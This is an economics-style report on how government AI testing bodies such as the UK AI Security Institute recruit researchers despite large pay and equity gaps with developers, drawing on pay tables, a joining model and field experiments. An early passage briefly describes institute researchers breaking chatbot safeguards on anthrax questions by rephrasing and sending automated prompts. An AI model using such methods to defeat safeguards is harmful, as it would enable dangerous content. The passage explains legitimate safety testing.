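# How public bodies recruit frontier AI researchers below market pay

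## The pay gap and what a non-salary draw has to make up

Several governments now run bodies that test or supervise the most capable AI models. The oldest is the UK's AI Security Institute, which started as a taskforce in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has a smaller testing centre, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. All of them need frontier AI researchers, scientists and engineers who can build, test or study the most capable models. The companies that build those models need the same people and pay them several times as much.

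A public body that cannot match market pay has to offer something else. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up, or demands, because of a job's other features. In frontier AI, the differential is large enough to be worth calculating in pounds before considering what could offset it.

### Why governments want these people on staff

In a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK institute, gave the usual argument against trusting developers' own safety tests: companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The article also describes how four researchers at the institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They first asked in various ways, then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until its safeguards failed. The team also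 broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model in about six hours. It passes its findings to the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses.

Testing safeguards takes people who understand how developers train them, can write a new attack when the old one stops working, and can tell whether a fix works. A government could hire contractors, but a contractor with those skills recruits from the same pool and will often want the developers as customers. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page gives another reason to hire staff directly, which is that responsible action on AI needs technical expertise "in the heart of government", close to the ministers who decide.

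The UK institute and the AI developers recruit from nearly the same pool of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advertised for a London researcher in alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). It looked for experience with language models and published papers in machine learning or AI safety. Someone with that background would also suit the UK institute, which is nearby.

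### What the UK institute pays

The AI Security Institute pays technical staff at five levels. The salaries below come from its *Expression of Interest*, an open call for technical applicants from August 2026. The last column applies the institute's pension rate to base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer pension (28.97% of base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
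| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

The base is a civil service salary, and the allowance lets the institute pay above the civil service bands. The institute also excludes these posts from the government's separate pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, on the ground that they need deep expertise in frontier AI safety. Staff receive the allowance monthly with their salary, but only the base counts towards their pension. At level 7 the employer contributes about £21,600 a year, whereas the same rate on the full £145,000 would give about £42,000.

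The institute appears to set total pay first, then use the allowance to cover the difference between that total and the base salary. An older version of the pay table, in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advert, lists a level 7 base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. So a civil service pay rise adds to a researcher's pension but not to their take-home pay.

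The totals have also changed little since the first adverts in November 2023, which offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. Levels 4 to 6 span exactly the same range today. Prices have risen since, so the same job now pays less in real terms.

This pay is still good by the standards of public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised in August 2026 for a research engineer to build AI agents that harden old industrial control systems, at £45,505 to £51,241 on a twelve-month contract. Its senior research associates get £57,000 to £58,482. The two scales meet only near the top, where the Turing's *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems* post, which involves leading a research programme, pays £96,000 to £115,000. A job at the UK institute is therefore a pay rise for most academics and needs no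 further inducement, but people who could get an offer from a developer are harder to recruit.

### What the developers pay

This comparison starts with salary because equity behaves so differently. In January 2026 Anthropic listed a research role at a base of £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity. The alignment post of April 2026 paid £260,000 to £370,000. In May, Built In listed another Anthropic role in London, *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, at £260,000 to £630,000. The alignment post is the fairest comparison with the institute's work. Its lowest salary is well over twice the middle of level 5, and its highest is about two and a half times level 7.

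Equity is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reported from Anthropic's share filing that the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $1.1 billion of it in stock. Annualized, that is about $460,000 per employee in salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax, and about $830,000 in stock. The average includes sales staff and executives as well as researchers.

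Even so, the stock figure is too low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that the company had recorded no expense for its restricted stock units because accounting rules let it wait until the listing. These units are promises of shares that mostly vest (become the employee's own) over four years. About $23.7 billion of the expense was still to be recorded over future years, or about $4.5 million per employee. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated by Fortune (2026).

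### The four draws

A non-salary draw is anything other than pay that makes a person willing to take a job. Public AI bodies rely on four.

Mission is the wish to do work that serves the public, which researchers who study government staff measure as public service motivation. Model access means working on several developers' models, often before release, when developers allow outside testing (pre-deployment access). An employee of one developer sees unreleased models only from that developer. Freedom to publish means being able to choose a research question and publish the answer without a product team's consent.

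The fourth draw is a short fixed term. People in government technology call this a tour of duty. The person joins public service for a set period, usually one to five years, and everybody expects them to leave afterward. It can be a secondment, which is a loan from one employer to another with a right to return. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, since renamed, advertised posts as loans or secondments of 12 to 24 months.

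### The joining condition

All this goes into one inequality. A researcher with an offer from a developer joins the public body if

V ≥ T × (D − P) + E + R − C

Here V is the value of the non-salary draws to that person over the whole term, in pounds, beyond any similar draws the developer offers. T is the length of the term in years, D is the developer's yearly salary, and P is the public body's yearly pay plus its pension contribution. E is the equity the person gives up, R is any loss on returning to industry (a lower grade, stale skills), and C is any career gain from having served.

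A mid-level researcher at the middle of level 5 gets about £128,000 a year (£110,000 in pay plus £17,900 in pension), against £260,000 at a developer, a gap of £132,000. A senior researcher at level 7 gets about £167,000 with pension, against £370,000, a gap of £203,000. For equity, we assume the mid-level researcher would get about £600,000 a year, the average Anthropic booked per head, and the senior researcher about £1.1 million, OpenAI's average. Individual offers will differ a good deal from both.

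The last two terms are guesses. I assume that returning after two years costs nothing and that returning after ten costs a year of developer salary. I also assume that the public post is worth £100,000 to the mid-level researcher's later career and nothing to the senior researcher's, because the senior researcher is already well known.

| | Mid-level, 2 years | Mid-level, 10 years | Senior, 2 years | Senior, 10 years |
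|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost | £264,000 | £1,320,000 | £406,000 | £2,030,000 |
| Equity forgone | £1,200,000 | £6,000,000 | £2,200,000 | £11,000,000 |
| Loss on return | £0 | £260,000 | £0 | £370,000 |
| Career gain | −£100,000 | −£100,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Draws must be worth | £1,364,000 | £7,480,000 | £2,606,000 | £13,400,000 |
| The same, per year | £682,000 | £748,000 | £1,303,000 | £1,340,000 |
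| Per year, if the equity proves worthless | £82,000 | £148,000 | £203,000 | £240,000 |

These sums ignore tax, pay rises and interest. Tax matters most. The UK takes 45% of income above about £125,000, so the gap in take-home pay would be little more than half the gap in salary.

Equity accounts for most of the gap in every column, so the institute could double its salaries and still leave most of it open. A two-year term costs the researcher far less in total than a ten-year term, but nearly the same per year, and the researcher enjoys the draws for only two years. A short term helps where it avoids a loss on return, or where the draws are most valuable at the start (the first unreleased model is presumably more exciting than later ones). If equity is excluded, length matters much more, with the mid-level cost rising from £82,000 a year to £148,000.

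### Who joins on these terms

Hardly anyone values mission and model access at £682,000 a year, but the UK institute doesn't need many such people. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express, while Anthropic and OpenAI together employ more than 9,000. What the typical researcher would accept therefore matters far less than what the keenest one in a hundred would accept, provided that they are also good at the job. Recruiting this way gets harder as a body grows, because each extra recruit values the non-salary draws a little less, so a body that filled 100 posts on mission cannot assume it could fill 1,000.

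Existing savings also affect how much the pay gap matters. If the senior researcher starts with £200,000, two years at the developer would leave them almost six times as rich, before tax and living costs, as two years at the institute. Someone who starts with £33 million would end up only about 8% richer, although the gap is the same £2.6 million. The non-salary draws probably work best on people who have already made their fortune and on people too young to have a mortgage or a family to support.

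A contract guarantees the salary, but not the rest of the draw. Model access depends on the developers' goodwill, since the UK institute has no regulatory power, and a minister can change the mission. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the developers stop sharing models for good, a researcher on a two-year term can expect 1.44 years of access, or 72% of the advertised access. On a ten-year term the figure is 3.6 years, or 36%. Researchers can limit the damage by resigning when access stops, but only if it is easy to return to industry. The risk of losing access is a better argument for short terms than the totals in the table.

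### The theory of motivated workers

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak set out the standard theory of this kind of recruitment in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus b and, if the worker shares the employer's mission, satisfaction worth θ. The worker's best choice is e = b + θ, so someone who shares the mission works harder for the same bonus than someone who doesn't.

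An employer who values success at π gains π − b each time the project succeeds, and so chooses the bonus b that maximises (π − b)(b + θ). That bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is greater than π. When the bonus is positive, the worker's effort is (π + θ)/2, so a stronger sense of mission gives the employer more effort for a smaller bonus. Workers and employers therefore have good reason to seek partners who share their mission, and mission-led organisations can get good work while paying small bonuses.

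The result holds only while the worker's outside offer is modest, and offers in frontier AI are right at that limit. Once another employer offers enough, the mission-led employer has to raise pay to keep even a devoted worker. Besley and Ghatak also identify a drawback of good matching. Staff who came for one mission resist a change to another, and they put in less effort if a new leader changes it anyway.

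The model treats profit-seeking employers as having no mission, which fits frontier AI developers badly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must weigh its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that it turns away technically gifted people who don't fit its culture. Both practices test for θ. A researcher who believes that a careful company at the frontier is the best protection against a careless one may get more sense of mission from the developer than from the government, in which case the mission part of V is negative.

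### After the share listings

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its staff then held about $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Holdings vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million, about 2,800 people more than $10 million and about 600 more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra gives a lower estimate of roughly 2,800 current and former employees with $1 million or more, partly because it counts only vested equity. Both firms' estimates come from models because the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

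Most of this was lucky timing. According to the New York Times analysis described in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 are now worth about $66 million on average once they vest, and the 940 people on staff at the end of that year gain the most. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an option price of $2.38 a share in June 2025 and a share price of $17.66 by that December. In hindsight, a researcher who chose the UK institute over Anthropic in 2024 gave up far more than any column of the table above shows, but nobody could have known the amount at the time to include it in the inequality.

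The listing has made some hundreds of early employees, and perhaps a couple of thousand, rich enough that the salary gap matters very little to them, as with the researcher with £33 million. Their unvested stock still gives them a reason to stay. Staff options had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. Staff would lose the remaining $46 billion if they left before it vested. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the 2026 results. The amount they would lose by leaving will fall each quarter, reaching zero in 2028 for somebody who joined in 2024 on a four-year schedule.

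A public tester will probably want recruits to sell the shares they keep. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the UK institute, sold his Anthropic stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. He called the choice "expensive". For anyone who does the same, E has to include the future growth of shares they already own, although a listing makes those shares easy to sell at a fair price.

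For everyone else, the financial case for joining a public body is unchanged or weaker. A new recruit at Anthropic now gets shares that convert readily into cash, so E is harder to dismiss as speculative. The potential gain is smaller, though, since a $1.5 trillion company would have to be worth $99 trillion to repeat that 66-fold rise. OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a listing, and the months before one are about the worst time to resign. The company's president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

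It is unknown whether rich researchers will leave. Very few did before the listing. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that staff knew what leaving would cost them. Some of the newly rich may also serve their idea of the public good without changing jobs. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* describes a scheme in which employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three for every one. An early employee with $40 million in vested stock could direct $80 million to charity this way, and two years of testing models for the government would have to look better than that. The UK institute could not have benefited immediately, because it had no technical vacancies open on 23 November, four days after the listing.

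## Field experiments on pay and purpose in recruitment

The joining condition gives the value that the non-salary draws must have, but not how many people value them that highly. The most direct way to find out is a field experiment in which an employer with real vacancies randomly varies the pay or the message that applicants see. None of the experiments below recruited AI researchers, and the sums involved were tiny compared with AI researchers' pay. But they test an old argument that governments should keep salaries low so that only people who care about the work apply.

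### Higher pay in Mexico and Uganda

In 2011 Mexico's federal government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of its poorest municipalities, some of which had serious drug violence. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied the recruitment drive, which offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen sites and 3,750 pesos at another 41. The 2,254 candidates sat a three-hour exam that measured reasoning, personality and public service motivation.

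The better-paid sites attracted 26% more applicants, although the margin of error includes zero. Their applicants were clearly stronger. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the reasoning test. About six applicants per better-paid site had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos, compared with about three per lower-paid site.

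Applicants at the better-paid sites also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the standard questionnaire for public service motivation. This difference is too small and uncertain to show that higher pay attracts public-spirited people, and these applicants were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year. But the questionnaire result makes a large loss of motivation unlikely. Higher pay also helped to fill the posts. Of the candidates selected, 58% took the job at the higher wage, compared with 43% at the lower one. Taking applications and acceptances together, a 33% rise in pay produced about 71% more recruits.

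Dal Bó and colleagues use a simple model to explain why higher pay need not attract less motivated candidates. A candidate joins if the wage plus the value they put on public service at least matches what they could earn elsewhere. If motivation and earning power are unrelated, a higher wage attracts people who care less, and average motivation falls. But average motivation can rise if the people who care most can also earn the most. Suppose three people value public service at 1, 2 and 3, and could earn 2, 5 and 8 elsewhere. They would need wages of 1, 3 and 5 to join. At a wage of 1, only the first person joins. Raising the wage to 3 also attracts the second, who is more motivated.

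In Uganda, higher expected pay discouraged the most socially motivated women from applying for a new job as community health promoters, for which the development organisation BRAC was recruiting in 2012. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings that potential applicants expected and found that they took higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community. The recruitment part of the study covered 4,863 potential applicants. Higher expected pay still raised the number of applications by 36%, which made BRAC's vacancies easier to fill, but it attracted fewer of the most socially motivated women, who stayed longer and performed better.

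The two results are compatible if the harm comes from what applicants infer from pay about an unfamiliar job. The Ugandan post combined commercial work with health promotion, so an applicant could reasonably take high earnings to mean that it was mostly about selling. The Mexican post was plainly a government job at either wage. A frontier AI researcher considering the UK institute can read its published work and talk to its staff, so they should learn little about its mission from the salary. A new, little-known body would have more reason to worry about what applicants infer from high pay.

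### Career or community in Zambia

Zambia's health ministry had the same worry in 2010, when it created a civil service post for health workers who would visit households in remote areas. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned one of two recruitment posters to each of 48 districts. One poster asked "Want to serve your community?" and the other invited people to "gain skills and boost your career", listing nurse and clinical officer among the later career steps. Neither mentioned pay. All the recruits then trained together for a year and got the same information about promotion, so any later difference in performance should come from who had applied.

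The ministry received 2,457 applications and interviewed 1,585 people. Those from the career districts had better exam results, and 25% of them aimed for a higher post in the ministry, compared with 19% in the community districts. They were also less attached to their community on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24), so this experiment is weak evidence that career prospects attract selfish people. Among the top three candidates for each health post, community attachment did not differ between the two groups of districts.

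Ashraf and colleagues had predicted this, because able people have more to give up. Suppose a public post pays £110,000, and a weaker candidate has an outside offer of £120,000 while a stronger one has an offer of £300,000. The weaker candidate will join if the mission is worth at least £10,000 a year to them, but the stronger one has to value it at £190,000 or more. If the salary rises to £145,000, the weaker candidate will come for the money alone, but the stronger one still has to value the mission at £155,000 or more. So a pay rise dilutes motivation mostly among the weaker candidates, and an employer who hires on ability avoids most of the dilution.

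The Zambian selection panels hired on ability. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised a candidate's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for ranking in the top three on commitment to the community. The people hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of underweight young children was 25% lower.

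These effects are very large for a change of poster. In a 2021 critique, James Wintrup used the trial to illustrate the pitfalls of randomised trials, especially their potential to do harm. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that the critique rested on misunderstandings. Other attempts to improve public services through recruitment have had less success. The slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* report a field experiment in which community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, but recruitment changed little.

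### Whether a message about purpose attracts anyone new

Public AI bodies tend to emphasise their mission in job advertisements, but the Zambian experiment provides little support for this approach. The community poster attracted 10 applicants per health post and the career poster 8.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The applicants who responded to the community poster were also less able.

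Elizabeth Linos (2018) got a more discouraging result when she tested recruitment messages for the police in a US city. A message about public service attracted almost no additional applicants. People sent messages about the challenge of the job or the career it offered were about three times as likely to apply as the control group. The new messages also made the applicant pool more diverse, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*.

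A likely explanation is that people who want to serve the public already know that the police do so, and they learn nothing new from the advert. Similarly, an AI researcher who worries about dangerous models has probably heard of the UK institute, but may not know how much computing power they would have, which models they would test or who their colleagues would be. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), in a report on police recruitment, suggested that outreach may work best on people who have already shown an interest in public service. This fits Linos's result. An employer can look for people who already care, then use the advert to describe the work.

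Only one of the experiments measured how much pay workers would give up for purpose. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired freelancers for short jobs on two online marketplaces, without telling them they were in an experiment, and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where freelancers bid for each job, those who read the message bid 44% less for the same work, and the best-qualified lowered their bids slightly more than the rest. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most jobs take a few minutes, the average worker barely responded, but the top performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

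This evidence for the mission draw may be weaker than it looks, because the workers may have accepted lower pay for another reason. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests that they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which even a selfish person wants. Such a sign matters most when the employer is a stranger on the internet, and much less when a candidate can ask a friend who works there.

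Burbano also distinguishes purpose in the work itself from purpose in the organisation. Both of her employers were profit-making companies, and the message described their good works while the task stayed the same. Someone who tests whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon finds purpose in the task, and the experiment does not measure how much pay a person would give up for that kind of purpose.

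### Attracting, selecting and keeping

*Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) divides recruitment into five steps: candidates apply, pass the assessment, accept the job, perform well and stay. Something that attracts candidates at one step can have no effect at the next. In Mexico, for instance, public service motivation did not predict who accepted an offer.

Higher pay raised acceptance mostly because more candidates could still be reached. Recruiters called selected candidates three to four weeks after the exam and could not reach about a third of them. The higher wage cut that share by 13.5 percentage points but reduced outright refusals by only 1.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the missing candidates had presumably taken other jobs or lost interest. The Behavioural Insights Team likewise found that many eligible candidates drop out of police recruitment because of administrative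 steps. Such losses probably matter even more in frontier AI, where candidates may already have a developer's offer while they wait for a government to finish its paperwork.

The Zambian result might not hold for an AI body, because researchers' ability is harder to judge. The Zambian panels could see exam certificates, but these are weak evidence of whether someone can find a new way past a model's safeguards. An employer that can't judge ability chooses more randomly, so the motivation of the average applicant matters as well as that of the best ones. A public body therefore needs a few excellent researchers to assess applicants before it can safely use pay to attract more.

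There is less evidence on retention than on recruitment. In Zambia, health workers recruited through the career posters were no more likely to leave their posts than the others. Few recruits seem to have used the career ladder, since by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training. In Uganda, according to Ashraf and colleagues, promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years. An AI body that advertises access to unreleased models and then loses that access could see a similar rise in departures, and its staff would find it easier to leave than the promoters did.

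### What carries over to frontier AI researchers

The typical applicant in the experiments on pay would not have taken a pay cut. At the low-wage sites in Mexico, the average applicant had last earned about 3,480 pesos and would get 3,750. At the high-wage sites, the figures were about 4,300 and 5,000. Only 14% of candidates across both types of site had a job when they applied. In Zambia, more than half of qualified people had no paid work.

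Frontier AI researchers do face a pay cut. A 33% raise, as in Mexico, would take pay in the middle of level 5 at the UK institute from £110,000 to about £146,000. That is still £114,000 below the lowest salary in Anthropic's alignment advert, before any equity. The Mexican figure of 71% more recruits comes from a labour market where the employer was already paying about the going rate, and there is no good reason to expect the same response when an employer pays so far below it.

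Burbano's freelancers accepted less money, but for Elance jobs, which are typically worth a few hundred dollars. A 44% discount on a $500 job is $220, or about a day's work at the site's average US rate of $28 an hour. The same discount on a £260,000 salary is about £114,000 a year, and would leave about £146,000, almost exactly what the institute pays at level 7. A person who gives up a day's pay for a decent employer may well not give up that much each year, plus equity, for two years. The employer's message also faced no competition from other employers' messages, whereas AI developers make their own claims to a mission.

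A public AI body also could not easily run its own experiment. Dal Bó and colleagues had to keep applicants from hearing about wages at other sites, which would be hard with frontier researchers because they know each other and talk. Even with 106 sites, the Mexican experiment could not establish whether higher pay raised the number of applicants, so a body with about 100 staff would have no chance of detecting an effect of that size. Dal Bó and colleagues also expected a pay rise to have less effect once rival employers raised their own wages. AI developers would respond too, and they can make a counter-offer to one researcher within a day.

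Still, the argument about able candidates gets stronger as outside offers grow. Somebody who turns down £260,000 to earn £145,000 wants something other than money, so a government has little reason to fear that a modest pay rise would fill its testing body with people who don't care about the work. But such a candidate may want a better CV or a look at a competitor's model rather than to serve the public. Some applicants also claim to have turned down offers from developers that they never received.

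Higher pay can also offset a specific drawback of a job, even when it still falls short of market pay. The Mexican recruiters assigned candidates to municipalities at random. Of the candidates they reached at the lower wage, 80% accepted a post within 100 km of home, but only 25% accepted one more than 200 km away. At the higher wage, acceptance stayed at around 80% even for the distant posts. A testing body that loses candidates because of a move abroad or a slow security clearance might prevent those losses with a fairly small payment.

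## Wage data and surveys on what researchers will give up

Most people in the field experiments were choosing between a modest job and a worse one. Scientists with doctorates are more like AI researchers, because many of them can earn more by giving up something they value. Research on these scientists mainly concerns the freedom to publish, and relies on either what employers offered or what scientists said in surveys. There is much less data on which jobs they took.

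### Several offers to the same biologist

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent work, most of them finishing temporary research posts. The survey asked about every job offer they had, including the salary, any stock options, the chances of promotion and whether the employer would let them publish in journals. After excluding people with only one offer, Stern had 66 biologists with a total of 166 offers. The average salary offered was about $62,000, and 91% of the offers allowed publishing.

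Comparing average pay in jobs that allow publishing with average pay in jobs that forbid it understates the pay scientists give up to publish if employers who allow publishing also hire better scientists, who get higher offers from everybody. Suppose a strong biologist has two offers of $80,000 that allow publishing and one of $100,000 that forbids it. A weaker biologist has one offer of $40,000 that allows it and two of $50,000 that forbid it. Both face a 20% pay cut for the freedom to publish. Yet the average is $66,667 both for the three jobs that allow publishing and for the three that forbid it, so comparing the averages shows no pay cut.

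Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person, with an equation of this form:

ln(wᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + d × Pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the salary in person i's offer j, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if that job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. aᵢ covers everything that raises or lowers all of that person's offers, including ability, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Comparing offers made to the same person removes aᵢ, so d measures the effect on pay of being allowed to publish. For both biologists in the example, d = ln(0.8), or about −0.22.

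The choice of method changes the result completely. The last column below converts each estimate of d into a percentage.

| Comparison | d | Standard error | Pay where publishing is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers pooled | +0.03 | 0.18 | 3% higher |
| Offers to the same person | −0.27 | 0.11 | 24% lower |
| The same, adjusted for type of employer, bonus, stock options and promotion | −0.18 | 0.10 | 16% lower |
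| The same, without academic offers | −0.14 | 0.08 | 13% lower |

The last row is the best guide to a choice between a public body and an AI developer, but it is uncertain, with a margin of error from a discount of about 26% to a premium of about 2%. Only ten or eleven of the offers forbade publishing, and only people who also had an offer that allowed it can contribute to d, so the estimates depend on about ten biologists at most. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reports the same pattern. The discount remains when the academic offers are excluded, but it depends on comparing offers made to the same person.

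It is also unclear whether the biologists accepted lower salaries for permission to publish itself, because jobs that allow it tend to offer other freedoms too. When Stern put several of these into one equation, the effect of permission to publish shrank to −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of being able to continue one's own research project was −0.17, or about 16% of salary. A public body that lets staff publish everything but chooses their projects may therefore be withholding the freedom that researchers value more.

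Stern's data also cover access to cutting-edge equipment, a rough counterpart to model access. Jobs with better equipment paid more, and the link disappeared once he left out academic offers. The data therefore show no sign that scientists take a pay cut for good tools. But laboratory equipment is a poor stand-in for a rival company's unreleased model, because several employers can buy the same instrument.

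### What PhD candidates say they would need

Salary offers show the going rate for a freedom but not how much people differ in the salary they would give up for it. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. *The Price of Silence* describes an earlier version with 1,400 life scientists, in which Sauermann and Roach asked for the lowest salary at which each person would take a job in industry. They varied the employer's publishing policy and kept the rest of the job the same.

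The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to accept a job that didn't allow publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). While 24% of candidates wanted nothing extra, some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. An 18% raise for not publishing is equivalent to a 15% pay cut for being allowed to publish, which is close to Stern's 13% for non-academic jobs. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one figure comes from real offers and the other from hypothetical ones.

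The candidates most likely to go into industrial research cared least about publishing, and more than a third of them would have given it up for no extra pay. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, likewise found that students who preferred industry were less attached to academic science and cared more about salary and access to resources. If the same is true of AI researchers, many of those now at a developer went there partly because they didn't mind the restrictions. Academics do mind, but they can already publish, so the freedom to publish gives them no reason to move to a public body, though the UK institute's higher pay does. That freedom should appeal most to people who are about to choose between a developer and a public body and haven't yet got used to either.

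Able candidates and those from top institutions wanted more pay to give up publishing. A public body that lets them publish can therefore save more on their pay, but Sauermann and Roach (2011), in a working paper also called *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, point out that the same people expect higher pay whatever the publishing policy. Suppose an average candidate would take £100,000 with publishing or £110,000 without, while a strong one would take £200,000 or £260,000. Freedom to publish saves the employer £60,000 on the strong candidate and only £10,000 on the average one, but the strong candidate still costs twice as much.

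Scientists will give up more pay to publish if they care more about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and less if they care more about money. Some publish in order to get a better-paid job later, and Sauermann and Roach warn that such people may soon demand a raise or leave. This is less of a problem for a body that expects its staff to leave after two years. The joining condition already includes the benefit of a better-paid later job in C, the later career gain, so counting it again in V would overstate the draws.

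### The discount set against the pay gap

The table applies these percentages to the earlier comparison between the UK institute and a developer that pays £260,000 to a mid-level researcher and £370,000 to a senior one. It covers the case most favourable to the institute, where the developer forbids all publishing and the institute allows all of it.

| Share of developer salary given up to publish | Mid-level: value per year | Mid-level: gap left | Senior: value per year | Senior: gap left |
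|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £132,000 | £0 | £203,000 |
| 13% (Stern, non-academic offers) | £34,000 | £98,000 | £48,000 | £155,000 |
| 15% (Sauermann and Roach, median) | £39,000 | £93,000 | £56,000 | £147,000 |
| 24% (Stern, all offers) | £62,000 | £70,000 | £89,000 | £114,000 |

Based on the median answer, freedom to publish closes a bit less than a third of the salary gap, and even the highest estimate closes less than half. Adding the £600,000 a year of equity assumed for the mid-level researcher brings the total gap to £732,000, and the median £39,000 closes about 5% of that. If researchers would give up 15% of their total pay, not just their salary, that would be £129,000 a year, which would still leave a gap of £603,000. This is a big extrapolation, since Stern's biologists were choosing between jobs paying around $62,000.

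Publishing alone would close the salary gap only if the mid-level researcher would accept a 51% pay cut to be able to publish. Such a researcher would want about twice the salary to give up publishing. The median PhD candidate values publishing far less than that, but the candidates who refused to give it up at virtually any salary do value it that much.

### When the developer also allows publishing

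Nine in ten offers in Stern's data allowed publishing, so a total ban is the exception. If a developer lets a researcher publish three papers out of four, the public body adds only the freedom to publish the fourth. Assuming the value is proportional, the £39,000 falls to just under £10,000. That may be too low, because the paper a company blocks could well be the one its author cares about most, such as a finding that a safeguard doesn't work. Credit in science also goes to whoever publishes first, so a six-month wait for approval can destroy most of a paper's value to its author even if the company eventually agrees.

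Apple's secrecy made it harder to recruit AI researchers, or at least the company thought so. 9to5Mac (2015) reported complaints from academics that Apple's AI staff took no part in the exchange of research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that "the really strong people" didn't want to work somewhere closed. Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, told Bloomberg, in *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015), that top students choosing a job cared most about publishing and staying visible in the field. Professors have their own reasons to favour openness, so their statements aren't proof, but Apple evidently agreed with them. By December 2016 it was opening up its AI research, and its research director, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, said the aim was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE (2016).

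Apple changed its policy within about 14 months, and a developer could tighten its rules just as fast. How much the freedom to publish helps a public body recruit therefore depends on decisions that the body doesn't control. When one company is secretive and its rivals are open, as in 2015, a researcher who wants to publish can go to a rival and keep a market salary. If all the leading developers restrict publication, only universities and public bodies still offer that freedom. So a public recruiter should look at how each developer currently reviews papers, how long approval takes and what it blocks, because a developer's reputation for openness may date from a period when it had less to lose by publishing.

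### What AI researchers say about government jobs

The surveys above covered scientists in general. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of people who completed AI-related PhDs at top American universities between 2014 and 2018. CSET emailed 2,325 people between November 2019 and January 2020 and got 254 completed surveys, a response rate of 11%.

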